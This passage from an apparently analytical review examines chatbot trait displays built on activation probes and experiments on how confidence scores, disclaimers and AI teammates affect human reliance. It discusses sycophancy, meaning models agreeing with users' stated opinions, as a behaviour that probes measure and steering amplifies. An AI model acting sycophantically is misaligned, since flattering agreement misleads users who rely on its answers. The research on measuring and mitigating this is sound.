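The researchers treat the last row as the main result. On that measure, the updating display also did better than the static one ($d$ = −0.32, $p$ = 0.037), but it had no significant advantage for ratings after the chat when the researchers used the first or last readings. The displays helped mainly with a role-playing chatbot, whose readings varied more than those of an ordinary assistant.

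These effects are modest. Errors in the first session had a standard deviation of roughly 0.17, so a $d$ of −0.36 corresponds to a difference of about 0.06, or 0.6 points on the original scale. The paper also gives an average error of 0.33 for the two display groups. Errors in the first session were between 0.6 and 0.7, so that average is hard to reconcile with such a small effect.

Over the study, people without a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot's behaviour (by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, $p$ = 0.046) and trusted it more (by 0.27 points, $p$ = 0.014). Those with a display did not become more confident. Karny and colleagues conclude that the displays temper overconfidence, but they don't report a direct comparison of the two groups. A significant change in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. In an earlier study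 by the same researchers, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), a static display raised trust but didn't change how people revised their chatbot's instructions.

### Scoring people against the display

The experiment's main weakness is that it judged participants against the same readings the display showed them. Someone who copied the chart would score well even if the chart were wrong. If a chatbot gave in to every opinion the user stated while its sycophancy reading stayed at −0.7, a participant who correctly rated it as sycophantic would get a large error.

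The researchers reply that participants couldn't just read off the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation. But someone can average a series of readings without considering what the chatbot wrote. The updating display did better than the static one only when participants' ratings were compared with the average of all the readings, and only people with the updating display had seen all of them. Also, the pre-chat rating form was right beside the chart, while the post-chat form appeared inside the chat interface.

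Participants didn't copy everything, or their errors before the chat would have been close to zero. But a display could reduce errors just by teaching people how to use the scale. Someone who gets the direction of every trait right but rates them all at 0.9, when the readings are all 0.3, has an error of 0.6. After seeing the chart, that person might give more moderate ratings without understanding the chatbot any better.

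In the first session, ten minutes of conversation moved people's ratings further from the readings. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people misunderstand the model, but the error would also rise if the readings were a poor measure of the behaviour people had just seen.

One participant asked the role-playing chatbot for advice about making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator, and described it as "very kind and empathetic". The participant looked at the display but preferred to judge from the replies, and gave empathy the highest possible rating. The empathy readings were negative at every turn, averaging −0.38, so the study counts the rating as a serious misjudgement. That trait alone put the participant's error at 0.56 or more. Yet the paper acknowledges that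 the replies read as supportive. If empathy means how the chatbot treats the user, the participant may have been right and the probe wrong.

Another case is more favourable to the readings, because a participant's judgement of the text agreed with readings they had never seen. The participant's static display showed slight empathy, but they found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The hidden readings had fallen to an average of −0.51 after the conversation turned to personal finance. The researchers selected this participant for having a low error, though, so the case can't show how often such agreement occurs.

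### Misread probes, labels and crowded displays

Probes often do worse on material unlike their training data, but even on familiar material they can measure something other than the behaviour they are labelled with. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained sycophancy probes on the same Llama model. They point out that a sycophantic reply and an honest agreement both repeat the user's claim, and that they didn't test whether their probes could tell the two apart. If a probe can't, a display based on it would warn users of sycophancy whenever the model correctly agreed with them.

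They also found that a direction can affect a model's judgement and its behaviour differently. At one steering strength, a sycophancy direction raised the average sycophancy of the model's replies from about 1 to more than 9 out of 10, as scored by another language model. The same steering made the model less likely to judge someone else's reply sycophantic. The steered replies were often incoherent, so this is an extreme case, but a reading along such a direction wouldn't have one obvious meaning for a user.

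A model's activations can also match a different style from the one its replies show. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) divided sycophancy into several modes and found that a model's activations were closest to a conflict-avoiding mode, while its replies more closely resembled a socially agreeable one. A label based on the activations would describe a style the user didn't see.

The six-trait display shows "honest" as the opposite of "sycophantic". A user could easily take a reading of 74% honest to mean that the answers are probably true, but a model can disagree with the user and still be wrong. The label also doesn't show that the ends of the scale are the extremes of some simulated conversations. The sycophancy reading may be insensitive too. In simulations with the assistant, messages designed to make it more sycophantic raised the reading by only 0.06, while messages designed to make it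 more empathetic raised the empathy reading by 0.66.

If users can edit the readings, the labels can mislead them about what an edit will do. Cheng and colleagues expected a model to be less sycophantic when they steered it toward assuming that the user wanted objectivity. Instead, its advice became vaguer and more hedged. A user who chose that setting to get a straight answer could get a less direct one.

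Users also have to read these readings while following a conversation. The updating display showed six traits with two labels each, a chart, a history panel and pulsing outlines that marked the trait with the largest change since the last message. People consulted it more often than the static chart but rated it less clear, at an average of 0.60 compared with 1.15 for the static chart on a scale from −3 to 3. The outlines could also miss gradual change. A trait that rose by 0.05 in each of ten turns would rise by 0.5 in total, but the display might never outline it if another trait changed more each turn.

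### Testing a display against behaviour

An independent test would measure the chatbot's behaviour without using its activations. Several people who hadn't seen the readings could rate each transcript for the same six traits. The researchers could then check whether participants with a display came closer to these raters' scores than participants without one. Karny and colleagues have published their data, so this may be possible without a new experiment. Comparing the raters' scores with the readings would also show how well the readings track behaviour.

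Sycophancy allows a more objective test because researchers can check the answers it produces. They could record a model's answer to a factual question, have the user state a wrong opinion, and ask participants for the probability that the model will change its answer. A Brier score would compare each prediction with what the model did. The questions should include cases where the user is right and the model should change its answer, so that participants can't do well by always expecting sycophancy.

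Some participants should see a false display, such as readings from another conversation. If their ratings follow it as closely as other participants' ratings follow the real display, the display is persuading them whether or not it is accurate. Another group could see the same chart with scores from a language model that was given only the chat text. If the activation readings did no better than those scores, a developer would have little reason to use probes.

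Finally, researchers should remove the display and ask participants to make some predictions about a new conversation. People who had learned how the chatbot responds to different messages would keep their advantage, while those who had relied on the display would lose it.

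## When calibrated trust leads to better decisions

A reader who can tell which answers are doubtful still has to decide what to do about them. Knowing that an answer is doubtful may not help if the reader's only alternative is their own guess.

### The value of knowing which answers are weak

Suppose half of a system's answers are 80% reliable, the other half are 40% reliable, and a label shows which is which. This is Model C, the model with perfectly calibrated confidence in the ten-question example. A person who always follows the system is right 60% of the time.

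Someone who is right 55% of the time alone can do better by following the strong half and overriding the weak half, which gives (80 + 55)/2, or 67.5%. Someone who is right 35% of the time alone would get only 57.5% that way, so this person should always follow the system. Both people may understand the label perfectly, but it improves only the first person's decisions. Compared with always following, the gain is

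$$G = w\,\max(h - r,\; 0)$$

where $w$ is the share of answers in the weak group, $r$ is their reliability, and $h$ is the person's own accuracy on the same questions.

Both cases assume the person is equally accurate in both halves, but questions that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. A person can be right 55% of the time overall and still gain nothing from the label, as the last row shows.

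| Person's own accuracy, strong half / weak half | Always follow | Override the weak half | Gain from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% / 55% | 60% | 67.5% | 7.5 points |
| 35% / 35% | 60% | 57.5% | None |
| 70% / 40% | 60% | 60% | None |

The label becomes useful to all three people if they can check answers. Suppose they have time to look up half of the questions, and looking one up gives the right answer 90% of the time. If they check a random half and follow the system on the rest, they get 75% right. If they use the label to check the weak half instead, they get 85% right.

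Declining to answer can also help. Someone who follows the strong half and leaves the rest blank gives 10 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 40, but only 40 right answers instead of 60. This is better overall if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. An experiment can't detect either benefit if participants must answer every question without outside help.

### Displayed confidence scores

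Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested a numerical confidence display with a conventional classifier, not a language model. Seventy-two participants predicted whether people described in census profiles earned more than $50,000, then chose between their own prediction and the classifier's. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the classifier was right about similar people.

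The display changed reliance as intended. People who saw it used the classifier's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it relied on the prediction about equally at every confidence level. But the two groups' final decisions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

The participants were right 65% of the time alone, compared with 75% for the classifier, and were less accurate than the classifier at every confidence level. Overriding its least confident predictions therefore didn't help them. When its confidence was high, they rarely disagreed with it, so trusting it more changed few decisions. Zhang and colleagues give both explanations, and suggest that displaying confidence might help more when people have information the classifier lacks.

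Yes-or-no questions make such gains harder. A calibrated classifier's preferred answer is always at least 50% likely to be right, so a person needs further information to improve on even its least confident predictions. The researchers tried to provide this by withholding marital status from one version of the classifier and telling participants that they had information it lacked. This made no significant difference to participants' trust. The information may have added little, since the classifier was 83% accurate without it and 84% accurate with it on ordinary test data.

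Steyvers and colleagues got a similar result with language models, where better judgement of the model's answers didn't make people's own answers more accurate. Their participants were close to the 35% case, since they did worse than the model when they disagreed with it.

### Combined performance across many experiments

People advised by an AI system can do better than they would without it but still worse than the system alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments, most of which used systems that were not generative. On average, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. The difference was −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' $g$, which is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Combinations did better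 than the best of the two alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse when the AI was better.

In the arithmetic above, a weak decision-maker who always follows the system neither gains nor loses from the label. The second result, by contrast, is a loss, which means that people overrode the system when they should have followed it, as the 35% person would by acting on the label.

A newer review by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. It reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers and has almost no overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone ($g$ = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone ($g$ = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). This shortfall is less certain than the review's size suggests, because only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also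 tested the AI alone. It is also slightly overstated, because using the better of two noisy averages as the standard sets that standard too high.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular use.

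Human-AI combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task. Experiments where the AI gave explanations also showed larger gains over humans alone. This doesn't establish that explanations help people recognise errors, because agreeing more often with a mostly accurate AI also raises accuracy. Neither review isolates the effect of showing people the system's confidence.

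### Expert players with two AI teammates

People whose own answers are usually worse than a system's can still gain from its advice if they can recognise a right answer that they couldn't recall. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Other entrants had built the agents from language models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

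On one type of question, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AI answers, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| At least one of the three answers | 81.2% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

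The teams did better than they could have by always choosing the better AI answer. The share of questions they got right was even slightly higher than the share on which anyone had started with the right answer, because they sometimes worked out a right answer during the discussion that no one had at the start.

This is a much better result than the average in the reviews, but the conditions favoured it. The question writers tried to write questions on which people and AI would have complementary strengths. The players also earned no points for their first answers and had more time to think before their final ones, so 42.8% may understate what they could do alone.

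The confidence scores seem to have contributed little. When asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. A player who went with the higher score would have chosen the wrong answer. The agents came from different builders, so their scores were not on a common scale.

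A researcher watched recordings of the games and noted what teams based their choices on. Among 307 revised answers where the team did not simply adopt an answer both agents gave, players relied on their own knowledge in about three-quarters of cases and were right in 90.9% of those. They relied on confidence scores in about 11 cases and were right in 6. That is too few cases to measure how useful the scores were, but it shows that these experts rarely used them. The analysis left out cases where no right answer was available, which raises all the accuracy figures.

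Agreement from an agent could mislead the teams. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the players kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%). Overall, they failed to adopt an available right answer only 3.9% of the time.

Gor and colleagues also report that players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. This appears to be a relative increase, such as from 50% to 56%. The main text gives no table or significance test for the figure, and the researchers did not assign explanations at random. As they acknowledge, an agent may write better explanations on easier questions. Explanations that cite clues are therefore worth testing in a controlled experiment, but this result is not yet good evidence that they cause better decisions.

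### Delegating before seeing the answer

Sometimes people have to decide whether to let a system act before they know what it will do. Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding the classifier's prediction from half of their participants. A high confidence score still made these people more willing to let it decide, but again their accuracy did not improve.

The trivia players made such decisions about a whole agent rather than a single answer. In the other part of each game, a moderator read a question aloud and any player or agent could interrupt to answer it. A team that interrupted with a wrong answer could lose points and its chance to answer the question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, as one team did after its agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

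Eight of the nine teams scored more points with muting than they would have by leaving their agents active, according to Gor and colleagues. These teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. Both figures are estimates because nobody can know what a human would have answered if the agent had not interrupted first.

Teams muted their agents later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases and earlier in 18%. Some delay is unavoidable because a team needs to see a few mistakes before it has a reason to act. The early decisions were further off, by an average of 9.8 questions in a 20-question game, and those teams lost the correct answers the agent would have given. The paper also states that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which doesn't fit these numbers. Even if the late decisions had been only slightly late, the average would have been at most about 1.8 questions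 early.

### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Developers can also try to change how much users rely on advice by changing how they present it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of doing this with 400 participants, using advice from GPT-4o. Participants answered two logic questions from a law-school entrance exam and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice, and answered again.

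One group saw ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, in red for tokens with a probability below about 37% and in pink for those below about 61%. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

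| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting and withholding the answer significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people seemed to follow right advice less. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of the first column to the second ($p$ = 0.04). The evidence for the disclaimer is weak because the researchers compared three methods and the improvement did not appear in the estimation task. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer, and these participants saw only four.

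None of the methods significantly changed accuracy. Overall, participants answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly before the advice and 46.1% after it. The advice was correct half the time, so always following it would have given about 50%.

Better reliance had little effect on accuracy partly because Bo and colleagues counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. Such a switch does not change accuracy, and since most first answers were wrong, many of the switches that the disclaimer prevented would have been of this kind. If people with right and wrong first answers followed advice at the same rates, the disclaimer's figures imply an accuracy gain of only about four percentage points. With about 200 answers per group, the standard error of the difference between groups is about five points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size.

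The methods also took different amounts of time. The disclaimer added little, but highlighting significantly increased the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. Withholding the answer nearly doubled this ratio in the estimation task, where participants had to do the final calculation themselves. Many seem to have decided that it wasn't worth the effort. If we count any move toward the advice as following it, they followed helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary advice, and unhelpful advice 57% of the time, compared with 85%.

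Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice. Someone who relied on confidence to decide which final answers to double-check could therefore pick the wrong ones.

### Learning whether a system is overconfident

People could correct for an overconfident system if they knew how far to discount its confidence scores. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice overconfidence. Participants identified cities from photographs with help from a simulated AI that gave preset answers. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

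In the first experiment, 126 people did ten practice tasks without learning whether any answers were right. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, then gave them feedback after each practice task and a summary at the end. The shares who recognised overconfidence and underconfidence rose to 74% and 76%.

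This doesn't show that people learned from feedback, since they could have repeated what the researchers had told them. Ten tasks would hardly have been enough to learn it. An AI that states 80% confidence but is right 70% of the time would average seven right answers in ten instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A ten-point gap would reach two standard errors only after about 84 answers, and few users see the correct answer to that many questions of one kind.

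Knowing about the miscalibration didn't lead to better decisions either. The table shows how much the AI's advice raised participants' accuracy in 30 later tasks without feedback.

| AI's average confidence | Gain without support | Gain with feedback and warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

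People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed less of its wrong advice, but also rejected more of its right advice. They trusted the answers themselves less, although these were as accurate as the answers the other groups saw. They could have subtracted ten points from each confidence score and kept using the answers. Correcting the scores before users see them therefore looks more promising than warning users that the scores are too high.

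Users may find it easier to learn which system to believe than how much to discount a percentage. In the trivia tournament, teams chose the right AI answer in 27.1% of disagreements at first and 75.0% by the end. Part of this rise may have occurred because the topics changed between rounds and only some teams reached the playoffs. Early confident errors can also slow this learning, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' game.

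### How a system's confidence changes people's own

People also need a realistic idea of their own accuracy to decide when to override a system. If the person who is right 35% of the time thinks they are right 55% of the time, they will override the weak half of the answers and lose 2.5 points.

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a system's stated confidence can change this self-assessment. In the study, 270 people predicted incomes from census profiles in three stages of 40 tasks, first alone, then with a conventional classifier, then alone again. On each task in the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the classifier's. The classifier was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%.

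Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the classifier's in the second stage (Cohen's $d$ = 0.42) and stayed closer in the third ($d$ = 0.30). Their accuracy did not change and averaged about 64%, so someone whose confidence matched the classifier's would have been overconfident by about 16 points.

Every participant used the same classifier, so practice could explain part of the shift in their self-confidence. But their self-confidence moved partway back after they stopped using the classifier, which we wouldn't expect from practice alone. A stronger test would be to assign people to classifiers with equal accuracy but different stated confidence, and check whether their self-confidence moved in different directions.

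Feedback after each task weakened the effect. Without feedback, participants' confidence was still significantly closer to the classifier's in the third stage than in the first, but with feedback the difference was no longer significant. Seeing their own mistakes may have given people a separate way to judge themselves.

Such a shift could undermine any method that gives each decision to the person or the classifier, whichever is more confident. One group in the experiment had this rule applied automatically. If both state about 80% confidence but one is right 64% of the time and the other 80%, their confidence no longer shows who should decide. Li and colleagues report that the shift affected people's calibration and the outcomes of the joint decisions.
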